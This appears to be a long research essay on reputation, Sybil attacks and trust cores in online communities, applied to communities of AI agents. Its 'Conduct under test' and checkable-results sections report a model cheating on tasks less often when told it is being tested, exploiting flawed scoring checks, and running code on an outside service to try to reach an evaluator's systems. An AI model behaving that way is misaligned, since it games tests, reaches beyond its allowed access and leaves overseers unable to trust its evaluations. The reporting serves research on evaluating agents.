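The order in which people left iWiW is less open to dispute. Users with few friends were the first to leave, and most long-standing users stayed almost until the end. *The role of geography in the complex diffusion of innovations* (2018) cites an earlier analysis of the same network, which also found that central users left after those on the periphery. Someone who watched only the core would have seen high stability while the collapse was already under way. In a mature community, departures from the periphery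 may therefore be an earlier sign of trouble than departures from the core.

### When a strong core does not help

The presence of experts can also reduce the activity of other members, according to Vranić and colleagues, who report this as a surprising result of *Evolution of Experts in Question Answering Communities* (Pal, Chang and Konstan, 2012). A likely reason is that people see little point in adding to a question that an expert has already answered. If so, the loss of activity is not necessarily harmful, since readers still get a good answer, but it could become harmful later if newcomers never get the practice they need to replace the experts.

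The effect may depend on a community's age. Vranić and colleagues also cite research by Santos and colleagues, who found that in the early stages of growing Stack Exchange sites, a small number of popular users prompted much of other users' activity. Later, casual users became more important in prompting activity.

A core can also become too small for its community. Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2017), in *The Size Conundrum*, examined 156 Stack Exchange sites and concluded that each had a stable core of long-term users who supplied a large share of the answers. But on most of the sites, the proportion of questions that received answers fell as the number of users grew.

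Dev and colleagues explain this with a formula that economists use for production, in which questions and answerers are the inputs and answers are the output. For Academia, a site about university life, the monthly figures fit

answers = 6.93 × questions^0.18 × answerers^0.65.

If the number of answerers doubles and the number of questions stays the same, the site gets only 57 per cent more answers (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57). If both double, it gets 78 per cent more, so the number of answers per question falls by 11 per cent. Later arrivals contribute less than the early ones did, and on most sites an additional user brings more questions than answers. The decline was much steeper on Super User, a site about computers, where a 1 per cent rise in users went with a 0.95 per cent fall in answers per question. At that rate, doubling the number of users would nearly halve the ratio. Only five sites showed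 a strong effect in the opposite direction, including one for researchers in theoretical computer science.

These sites had become less useful to the average person asking a question, but they had not closed. All had been active for at least a year after their initial growth, so the study cannot show whether a stable core helps a site through its first months. Every site had a stable core, yet their later results differed widely. In an agent community, operators could ease a shortage of good answerers by copying the competent agents, though the copies would share the same blind spots.

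### Stack Overflow after chatbots

Stack Overflow is hard to reconcile with the idea that trusted members keep a community alive. It had many established contributors with high reputations, but the number of new questions still fell from roughly 200,000 a month around 2014 to fewer than 10,000 a month by the end of 2025. These figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's records.

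The decline began long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots cannot be the whole explanation. Dev and colleagues cite an earlier case study by Srba and Bielikova, who already described the site as failing and blamed low-quality posts by novices and careless users.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect on activity at Stack Overflow. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users reduced their contributions by similar amounts, and votes on posts showed no significant change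 in quality.

This pattern fits an outside substitute better than a loss of trust in the people answering. A programmer who gets a usable answer from a chatbot in seconds has no reason to post the question and wait, however reliable the site's experts are. The periphery had asked most of the questions on Stack Overflow, so the core was left with fewer to answer and no way to replace them. Friendster and iWiW similarly lost their users to a rival, though in their case the rival became more attractive as users' friends moved there.

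The decline also shows that a community can persist more in some ways than in others. The platform is still open and its old answers are still available, but users post only a small fraction of the questions and answers they once did.

These results are consistent with the Stack Exchange finding about young communities. Stack Overflow was fourteen years old when ChatGPT appeared, and iWiW was about eight when its users began to leave in large numbers. In its first weeks a community has few answers and may depend on a handful of people who keep coming back, as the concentration of early posts on Reddit suggests. Those people can do much less to keep a community going when a competitor removes the need for it.

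## Theory of reputation when identities are free to copy

Suppose a community has 100 accounts with a mean reputation of 10. One operator then adds 100 copies of a single agent, each with a score of 75. Under the dynamic reputation score, an account that posts once a day by script approaches this level. The community's mean rises to (100 × 10 + 100 × 75)/200 = 42.5, although none of the original members has become more reliable.

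Other averages help only a little. If all the original members score below 75, the median stays within their range while they outnumber the copies, but becomes 75 once the copies outnumber them. Counting each operator once would give (100 × 10 + 75)/101 = 10.6 if each original member had a separate operator, but outsiders often cannot tell who runs which account. Economists have a similar problem when they measure inequality among pseudonymous accounts. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) shows that a measure can resist fake identities only by giving up some properties economists usually want.

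Copies can also look like a core. Suppose an operator adds 20 of them to the ten-member community from earlier. In one month, one comment links each pair of copies, which takes 190 comments. Each copy also comments on posts by five of the original members, spread so that each original member receives comments from ten copies. That takes another 100 comments, bringing the total to about 15 per copy. The density of links is now 1 among the copies, 0.5 between copies and original members, and 0.33 among the original members, which is the order that defines a core and a periphery. The k-cores method identifies exactly the 20 copies as the core, at k = 19. The old core, A, B, C and D, is now in the periphery. If the operator repeats this schedule every month, core stability will be 100 per cent.

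### Why newcomers pay when names are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates what a community loses when its members can freely abandon a name with a bad reputation. In its model, members meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After each period, a fraction α of the members leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name.

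When names are permanent, members can trust newcomers from the start and cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. A member who cheats gains 1 today and loses 2 in the next period, unless they leave first. If a tenth of the members leave each period, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than the gain from cheating.

When members can easily take new names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer and escape punishment. Members could deter selfish cheats by threatening to stop cooperating with everybody, for good, as soon as anyone cheats. But then a single mistake or one malicious member would end all cooperation, and in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

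A sturdier rule imposes dues on newcomers. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran is sometimes allowed to cheat. A member who cheats and returns under a new name owes dues again. With α = 0.1, the member is still there in the next period with probability 0.9. If dues apply in that period, the new name lowers the member's payoff by 2 when the member meets a veteran. It lowers the payoff by 1 when the member meets another newcomer, because a veteran in the same position could have collected dues. The average loss is 1.9. To cancel the gain of 1 from cheating, dues therefore have to apply about 58 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.58 × 1.9 ≈ 1).

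Friedman and Resnick give real examples of this rule. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send their card first.

The average payoff under this rule is

1 − α/(2 − α),

or 0.947 when α = 0.1, compared with 1 when names are permanent. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where mistakes are rare and α is below 0.3. Veterans must be better off than newcomers by enough to make a good name worth keeping, and the cheapest way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. If newcomers instead began with small, low-value dealings, they would lose out and nobody would gain.

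The loss grows with turnover. At α = 0.3, the average payoff is 0.82. When α exceeds about 0.38, the formula requires dues more than 100 per cent of the time, so even imposing dues on every newcomer would not deter a cheat. Turnover could easily be that high on a platform where operators start and abandon agents every day.

A new community has no veterans to collect dues from newcomers, but in the model this hardly matters. The founders are all newcomers in the first period, and newcomers cooperate with one another. A founder who cheats has to return as a newcomer in the second period, when nearly everyone else is already a veteran, because one period of good conduct is enough to become one. The threat of owing dues therefore deters cheating from the start. The theorem also averages payoffs over endless play, so a few bad weeks at the start would not affect them.

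Real records take longer to build. If members need a month of good conduct before others treat them as established, a founder who cheats on day five and registers again loses only five days of progress, and no member is yet established enough to demand dues from the new account. Cheaters therefore lose the least at the beginning, when the community is most vulnerable. An operator could also exploit the rule by registering many accounts on the first day, behaving well for a month and then collecting dues from honest latecomers. Friedman and Resnick's theorem does not cover this strategy, because each player in their game has only one name at a time.

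An entry fee could replace the dues and would work from the first day, but a single fee doesn't suit members who differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which α = 0.1 and each unit paid reduces a rich member's payoff by only 0.01. The fee has to be about 111 to deter rich members from cheating and buying a new name, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 ≈ 1. A poor member's payoff falls by the full fee, and they can expect to gain at most 10 from a lifetime in the community, so the poor don't join. A single fee for agents would have the same problem, because their operators range from hobbyists to large companies.

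Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to one name. An intermediary gives each person a single certified name per community, without learning which name it is. They compare the method to sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name on the letter. The intermediary checks that the applicant has not applied before, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the applicant can show to other members. Members cooperate with newcomers who have certified names and refuse to cooperate with anyone else. The average payoff returns to 1, apart from losses from honest mistakes, and newcomers no longer have to pay.

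With agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, because otherwise any copy could apply as a new individual. This would prevent one operator from supplying the whole core. But a company with ten useful, quite different agents would also get only one name, and the certificate would not show a change of base model.

### Whether members can detect copies themselves

Certified names require somebody to check that each applicant is a different person. Douceur examined whether the members of a network could do this without a central authority. He assumed, in the defenders' favour, that every message arrives, nobody can block the network and nobody can forge a signature. But members know one another only through messages, so two accounts can prove they have different operators only by doing something one operator could not do alone.

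One such test gives every account a different puzzle at the same moment. The account has to find a number that a standard scrambling function turns into a result with a required run of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking the answer takes a single step. An operator with one computer could not solve a thousand of them in time.

The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, though, so an operator with a thousand times as much computing power can pass it for a thousand accounts. The community must also test everybody at once, because if it tests newcomers as they arrive, one computer can pass the test for one account after another without limit. A growing community can hardly retest all its members whenever somebody joins.

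Letting trusted members vouch for newcomers makes it easier for one operator to get many accounts accepted. If three vouchers are enough, an operator with three accepted accounts can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an operator who can pass the test with only one account at a time may get many accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, that operator can show a different account to each group of three, and 33 accounts will each have three honest vouchers. An early core that admits members by recommendation is therefore only as reliable as the first few members it admits.

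Puzzles suit agent communities especially badly, because large operators already buy computing power in bulk. A community could instead require proof that a person is behind each account. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* mentions "pseudonym parties", where people obtain their identities in person. These would limit the number of accounts per operator but add a slow human step to a system whose members are programs.

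Douceur's result allows for a central authority, which most commercial platforms have. A company that asks for a phone number or a payment card relies on the issuer to limit how many one person can have. Douceur warns that such reliance is often hidden. For example, some networks told members apart by their internet addresses, and a change in how computers obtain addresses could remove that protection even if the network's own rules stayed the same. His proofs concern what an attacker can do, so how often such attacks happen on agent platforms has to be measured.

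### Scores that extra accounts cannot improve

A community that cannot count its operators might still try to compute scores that operators cannot raise by copying identities. A reputation function takes the network of who trusts whom, and by how much, and gives each member a score. The function is symmetric if each score depends only on the member's position in the network, not on the member's name. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, is symmetric in its usual form.

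A reputation function is sybilproof if no member can gain by creating more accounts. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) sets out two versions of this requirement. A function is value-sybilproof if none of a member's accounts can get a higher score than the member would have had with one account. It is rank-sybilproof if none of them can catch up with anyone who was ahead of the member when the member had only one account.

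Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, except trivial ones such as a function that gives everybody the same score. In the case of ranks, suppose J has a lower score than A. J's operator copies every member and gives the copies the same trust in one another as the originals have, so the network now consists of two identical halves. Exchanging the halves leaves the network unchanged, so a symmetric function must give A's copy the same score as A. J's operator owns that copy and has therefore matched A's score, although no honest member trusts any of the new accounts.

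A symmetric function cannot ignore a separate cluster that nobody in the real community trusts, because it cannot use information about which half is the real community. According to Loiseau, the theorem still holds if the attacker can add only one account rather than a whole second community.

The theorem does not rule out functions that start from a particular member. Suppose you rank everyone by how few steps of trust separate them from you. If an operator has one account that somebody already trusts, you can reach the operator's copies only through that account, so every copy is at least one step further away. The copies cannot bring the account closer to you or push anyone ahead of it further back. PathRank uses this idea, and Loiseau lists it as both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof.

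A maximum-flow rating, which measures how much trust can pass from you to another member through the links between you, is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof. *Anduin* (2026) uses one to cap a seller's score at what the buyer has already paid to known sellers. *MeritRank* (2022) tries to limit the gain from Sybil identities rather than prevent it entirely. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, argue that networks whose members do work for one another need stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

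A symmetric score can still be useful. Under the theorem, some member of some network can gain from extra accounts, but the gain may be small or not worth the resources it takes. The theorem also applies only to scores computed from the trust network alone, and a community can add other evidence, such as a check on whether a job was done properly. Since the theorem concerns a single snapshot of the network, it has no direct implications for how long a community will last.

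If reputation scores depend on which member the calculation starts from, two members can correctly give the same agent different scores. The community then has no single average reputation to compare with another community's, so a researcher would have to choose which member's point of view to use.

### Starting from a trusted seed

A trusted seed is a set of participants whom the designers of a rating method trust in advance. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, used one to protect file-sharing networks from members who offered fake files. Each member counts its good downloads from every other member and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces negative results with zero, then divides by the total so that its trust in others adds up to 1. The table of these numbers is C. The global scores t satisfy

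t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

The term Cᵀt adds up the trust each member receives, weighting each rating by how trusted the rater is. In the list p, the seed members share a total of 1 equally and everyone else has 0. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the seed counts.

The calculation is like a person wandering through the network. At each step they usually move to someone the current member trusts, but with probability a they jump back to the seed. A member's score is the share of time the wanderer spends at that member.

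In an example with four accounts, A and B are honest, and one operator runs X and Y. A trusts only B. B gives 0.8 of its trust to A and 0.2 to X, which once supplied a good file. X and Y trust only each other. The table gives the final scores for four choices of seed, with a = 0.2 whenever there is a seed.

| Seed | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four accounts equally | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
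| A only | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| X only | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Without a seed, the wanderer eventually follows B's link to X and never gets out. If all four accounts start with equal scores, X and Y together have 60 per cent of the trust after two rounds of calculation, 68 per cent after four and about 95 per cent after twenty. Dividing the seed equally among all accounts leaves A and B with some trust, but the operator still has 65 per cent and could get more by adding accounts, because each would receive its own share of the seed.

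With A as the seed, X and Y together hold 26 per cent of the trust. The operator could add a thousand more copies without raising that total, because trust enters the group only through B's link to X. The seed therefore limits the gain from copying, but it does not make EigenTrust sybilproof. If X had no partner and rated nobody, Kamvar and colleagues' rule would assign its trust to the seed, and X would score 0.07. Adding Y raises X's score to 0.15.

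The average EigenTrust score is useless as a sign of a community's health. The scores always add up to 1, so the average for four accounts is 0.25 in every row of the table, whether the honest members have most of the trust or none. Adding accounts lowers the average.

Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 60 ordinary honest members, three trusted ones and a varying number of malicious members who always uploaded fake files. Even when 70 per cent of the network was malicious, only about 10 per cent of downloads were fake. Roughly half of those were unavoidable, since honest members uploaded bad files by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The result assumes that the scores were computed correctly. Members compute one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with over 40 per cent of the accounts could influence the outcome. Kamvar and colleagues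 thought this unlikely unless one attacker had created thousands of accounts, and suggested charging for entry to prevent that.

EigenTrust also gives each member one score for all tasks, so an agent could earn trust on simple tasks and then use it to win work it does badly. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* therefore proposes a version of EigenTrust with separate scores for different topics.

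A seed is a core that somebody chooses in advance, whereas the core in the Stack Exchange comparison emerged from activity and researchers identified it afterwards. In another of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, 20 honest members started without a seed and always downloaded from the most trusted member who had the file. In each run, a different member came to supply almost every file it could. A dominant member can apparently emerge largely through early luck, even when nobody is malicious.

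The most trusted members are not necessarily the seed members. In the simulations, seed members had above-average scores but rarely the highest, so a researcher who looked only at the top scores would miss most of the seed. When designers choose the core, its stability is 100 per cent as long as they keep the same accounts in the seed.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the seed from the first few members to join, because designers and early users have little reason to destroy a network they helped to build. This is the closest the theory comes to explaining why an early core might matter. The reasoning is sound if the early members are separate people who have put work into the project, but on an open agent platform, one operator could register the first thousand accounts within an hour of launch. Kamvar and colleagues also recommend a very small seed, because a single malicious member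 in it would undermine the scores.

In a young community, even a good seed may have few honest links through which to spread trust. SybilGuard and SybilRank, two other methods that spread trust outwards from honest members, depend on those members having many links to one another and few to the attacker's accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat such methods. In the first weeks almost everyone is at the edge, because honest members have not yet had time to deal with one another, while an operator's copies can form all their links on the first day.

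### Records that change hands

All these methods assume that an account's past conduct describes whoever controls it now. The economist Steven Tadelis dropped that assumption in a 1999 model in which people can trade names. In Friedman and Resnick's summary, more skilled owners may sell their names to less skilled ones, so a good name still indicates skill, but less reliably.

Suppose capable agents complete 95 per cent of their jobs and weak ones 60 per cent, and that half of all agents are weak. A customer who chooses at random gets a good result 77.5 per cent of the time. If only capable agents can build a spotless record, choosing an agent with one raises this to 95 per cent. If the owners of a fifth of the spotless accounts then sell them to operators of weak agents, and customers cannot see the sales, the figure falls to 88 per cent. This is still better than choosing at random, but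 customers can no longer be sure that an agent with a spotless record is capable.

Trade in accounts can also improve behaviour. An operator who plans to leave next week has little reason to behave well, because a good reputation will soon be useless to them. If they can sell the account, they have a reason to protect its record until they leave. Friedman and Resnick attribute this argument to a later model by Tadelis (2000), in which owners sell their names privately when they leave.

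The measures from the Stack Exchange study do not detect the sale of an account, because the account stays in the core, keeps its score and can carry on posting at the same rate. A community could block open sales by attaching each record to a token that its owner cannot transfer, but the owner could still give a buyer the password or key that controls the account.

The damage is greatest if the account sold belongs to the seed. Suppose A, the only seed member in the four-account example, sells its account to the operator of X and Y, who redirects all of A's trust to X. The scores become 0.20 for A, 0.44 for X and 0.36 for Y, so the operator has all the trust in the network. B's score falls from 0.33 to 0, although its behavior hasn't changed.

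## Theory of reputation when reliability is hard to check

An account that has never changed hands can still have a misleading record if its raters missed its mistakes. A good record is weaker evidence of reliability when unreliable agents also often get good ratings.

Under Bayes' rule, each rating multiplies the odds that an agent is reliable by the probability that a reliable agent would get that rating, divided by the probability that an unreliable one would. If reliable agents get good ratings 95 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 40 per cent, a good rating multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4, and ten in a row multiply them by about 5,700. In a community where one agent in ten is reliable, an agent with ten good ratings is then 99.8 per cent likely to be reliable.

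If raters miss two-thirds of the unreliable agents' faults, these agents get good ratings 80 per cent of the time. Ten good ratings then multiply the odds that an agent is reliable by only about 5.6. The probability that it is reliable rises from 10 to 38 per cent, so an agent with the same perfect record as before is probably unreliable.

Bad ratings lose less of their value than good ones when raters are careless. One bad rating divides the odds by 12 when raters are careful and by 4 when they are not, so it takes about three good ratings to cancel a bad one in the first case and about eight in the second. A running total that counts +1 and −1, like eBay's, gives bad ratings too little weight in both cases.

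Careless raters also raise a community's average reputation. If half the members are reliable, 67.5 per cent of ratings are good when raters are careful and 87.5 per cent when they are careless. A community with careful raters and 80 per cent reliable members would get only 84 per cent good ratings, so it would look worse than the careless community even though more of its members are reliable.

Agents that rate one another may miss mistakes they would have made themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had chosen the same one, so judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.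 An unusually capable newcomer could therefore get a poor reputation in a community of weaker agents.

### Why a good reputation can fade

Operators can also change how carefully their agents work. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, asked whether someone can permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that is against their immediate interest. In their model, one long-lived player deals with a succession of others who each play once. If we treat the long-lived player as an operator and the others as customers, their main example has the following payoffs, with the operator's first in each cell.

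| | Customer offers a large job | Customer offers a small job |
|---|---|---|
| Operator works carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Operator works carelessly | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The operator always earns 1 more by being careless. Customers prefer to offer a large job only if they expect careful work at least half the time. If the two dealt only once, the operator would therefore be careless and the customer would offer a small job, although both would do better with careful work on a large one.

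Customers see only a public signal of how carefully the operator works, such as a rating, which is good more often after careful work. The operator's reputation is the probability customers assign to it being a committed type, which always works carefully.

This possibility gives an ordinary operator a reason to imitate the committed type. If the operator is patient enough, it works carefully and customers give it large jobs for a long time at the start. But it cannot imitate the committed type perfectly forever. If customers were sure that even an ordinary operator would work carefully, they would blame a bad rating on bad luck, and the operator could be careless without consequence. An ordinary operator must therefore be careless some of the time, which makes its ratings slightly worse. Cripps and colleagues proved that customers eventually detect the difference, and that the operator's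 reputation for commitment falls to zero.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose an ordinary operator is careless on one job in twenty, and customers know this. Careful work gets a good rating 95 per cent of the time and careless work 40 per cent. A bad rating then divides the odds that an operator is committed to careful work by only 1.55. For an ordinary operator, these odds typically halve over a hundred jobs and fall by a factor of nearly a thousand over a thousand jobs. If careless work gets a good rating 80 per cent of the time, a thousand jobs typically reduce the odds by less than half. An undeserved reputation therefore lasts about twelve times as long when raters miss most faults. This makes a long-lasting reputation weaker evidence of reliability in a community that checks work badly.

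The theorem requires that:

- every signal is possible after any behaviour, so a bad rating never proves carelessness;
- customers can eventually tell careful from careless work by how often each signal appears;
- customers have a single best response to the committed behaviour, and an ordinary operator would gain by departing from that behaviour;
- the operator's type never changes.

A reputation could last if customers could see the work itself, because one lapse would expose the operator and could end their trust. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, covers cases where the holder of a reputation cannot tell what others believe about them.

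The third condition may distinguish human volunteers from agents. Someone who answers physics questions because they enjoy it has little to gain from answering badly, so their good reputation can last. An operator who pays for computing, by contrast, is always tempted to use a cheaper model or have the agent spend less time on each job.

Early trust is especially hard to interpret in this model because both types work carefully at first. Even many good ratings from the first few months barely distinguish them. The 180 days that Vranić and colleagues studied could all fall within this early stage. If so, the same measures could identify a trusted core of agents without showing whether its members would stay reliable.

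Useful exchange can continue after a reputation fades. In the example, the operator and customers could settle into careless work on small jobs, or into an arrangement where the operator works carefully half the time and customers offer large jobs more often after a good rating. If customers look only at the latest rating, a patient operator has enough reason to keep the second arrangement when careless work gets good ratings 40 per cent of the time, but not when it gets them 80 per cent.

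### A new model behind an old account

An operator can change an agent's type overnight by replacing its base model or rewriting its instructions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) points out that an agent may commit to a policy in words and then break it under pressure, so asking the agent about its policy is not enough to reveal the change.

Old ratings are limited evidence of reliability because an agent may have changed since it was rated. If there is a one in ten chance that its operator has switched to an unreliable model since the last rating, the probability that the agent is reliable cannot exceed 90 per cent, even if it has ten thousand good ratings.

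An agent's lifetime average may barely fall when it becomes less reliable. If an agent has 950 good ratings out of 1,000, and only 20 of its next 50 are good, its share of good ratings falls from 95 to 92.4 per cent. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent that misbehaves under its existing name loses some of its score but keeps the maturity of its record. It loses both if it has to start again under a new name, so an operator with a long record has good reason to keep the account and change what runs behind it.

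*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of model should cancel the earlier evidence and trigger new checks. Evidence would also expire after a set time, in case nobody noticed a change. This is sensible, but someone has to disclose or detect each change, and operators who upgraded honestly would lose their records too. If most of a young community's core ran on one base model and upgraded in the same week, the community would have few established members until the new checks were complete.

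Cripps and colleagues point out that reputations can matter in the long run if the holder's type may change at any time. Customers then never become certain about an operator, so recent ratings keep affecting their decisions and the operator always has something to lose.

### Agents that fail together

A core of a hundred trusted agents is worth much less as a safeguard if they all make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. The information from n agents is then equivalent to that from

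n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 agents with ρ = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. A thousand agents would also be worth about two, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Independent errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a shared error remains however many agents we add. A hundred agents can still do a hundred jobs, but their agreement tells us little more than the agreement of two independent agents would.

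Researchers have found that errors are substantially correlated even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. People share errors too, but less often. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions.

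The correlation depends on the task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of test questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for three models that forecast events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where either failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the correlation, but choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it further.

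Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, both accept 1 per cent of false claims when their errors are unrelated and about 9 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.92. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as its independence.

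Choosing the best agents for the core could make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A community that promotes its most accurate agents may therefore have a core that is usually more reliable but whose members are more likely to fail together.

Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all the agents in a core will fail together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two. They never all fail together if the number of failures on each task is always even, but they can all fail on a quarter of tasks if it is always odd. Chen found that 67 real models all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That figure rests on only 17 problems,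 and it comes from a test rather than from deployed systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

The same reasoning applies to raters. If ten raters have an error correlation of 0.39, their ratings carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. As a rough guide, ten good ratings from careful raters would multiply the odds of reliability by about 7, compared with 5,700 if their errors were independent.

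### Conduct under test

A community could set newcomers test jobs before trusting them, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post based on a few days' work, the researcher peralice gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

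These figures greatly affect how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose we want to distinguish an agent that never cheats from one that cheats at Fable 5.2's rates. Ten clean runs multiply the odds in favour of the honest agent by about 64 without the added line, but only by about 2 with it.

Tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in real use at OpenAI. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the results in opposite directions, so the agents' guesses about what testers wanted may explain part of the gap.

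Testers may also find it harder to detect such differences. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

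Ratings from real jobs avoid part of this problem because they record how agents behave in use. But if everyone knows that newcomers are on probation, a community's first weeks are also a kind of test. An agent or its operator may behave well until the community trusts it, and the early core would then consist of agents that passed this test.

### Tasks with checkable results

Many of these difficulties are much smaller when customers can check the work, for example by running a program against tests or confirming a delivery before releasing payment. They can then judge each result separately, without needing to know whether the operator changed the model last night. Careful work sometimes fails, so Cripps and colleagues' theorem can still apply, but careless operators lose their reputations much sooner when bad work rarely gets a good rating.

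Checking results does not make failures independent. Two studies, by Chen and by Bhardwaj and colleagues, scored results with a program instead of a model and still found that models often failed together. With such checks, a community would at least discover these failures quickly and could look for a different agent.

Agents can also exploit a flawed check. On a programming task with known scoring weaknesses, peralice found that Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

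Much of what a question-and-answer community produces is harder to check. A programmer can run suggested code within minutes, but no quick test can settle whether an interpretation of a novel is sound. A completed payment for advice does not show whether the advice was good.

Customers who can check every result have less need for a trusted core, although knowing whom to ask still helps them avoid failed attempts. A stable core should therefore matter most to a community's survival when its work is hard to check, but that is also when ratings are least useful for identifying members who deserve to be in it.

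## Experiments on reputation among language-model agents

Researchers can rerun a community of agents under different conditions, which they can't do with an existing community like Stack Exchange. In several experiments, they put small populations of language-model agents into games where an agent has to give up resources to help others, and varied what the agents could learn about one another.

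### The donation game

In the donation game, members meet in random pairs. One is the donor, who can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Suppose c is 1, b is 5, and members alternate between donor and recipient. Over two rounds, each member gains 4 if everybody gives and nothing if nobody does. But a donor always saves 1 by refusing, and the same two members never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour.

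Giving can still pay through indirect reciprocity, in which members help those who have helped others. Suppose donors refuse anybody who has ever refused. A donor who keeps 1 today then loses 5 in the next round. Let γ be the weight a member puts on the next round relative to this one. A donor who always gives can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

and one who refuses can expect 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this example.

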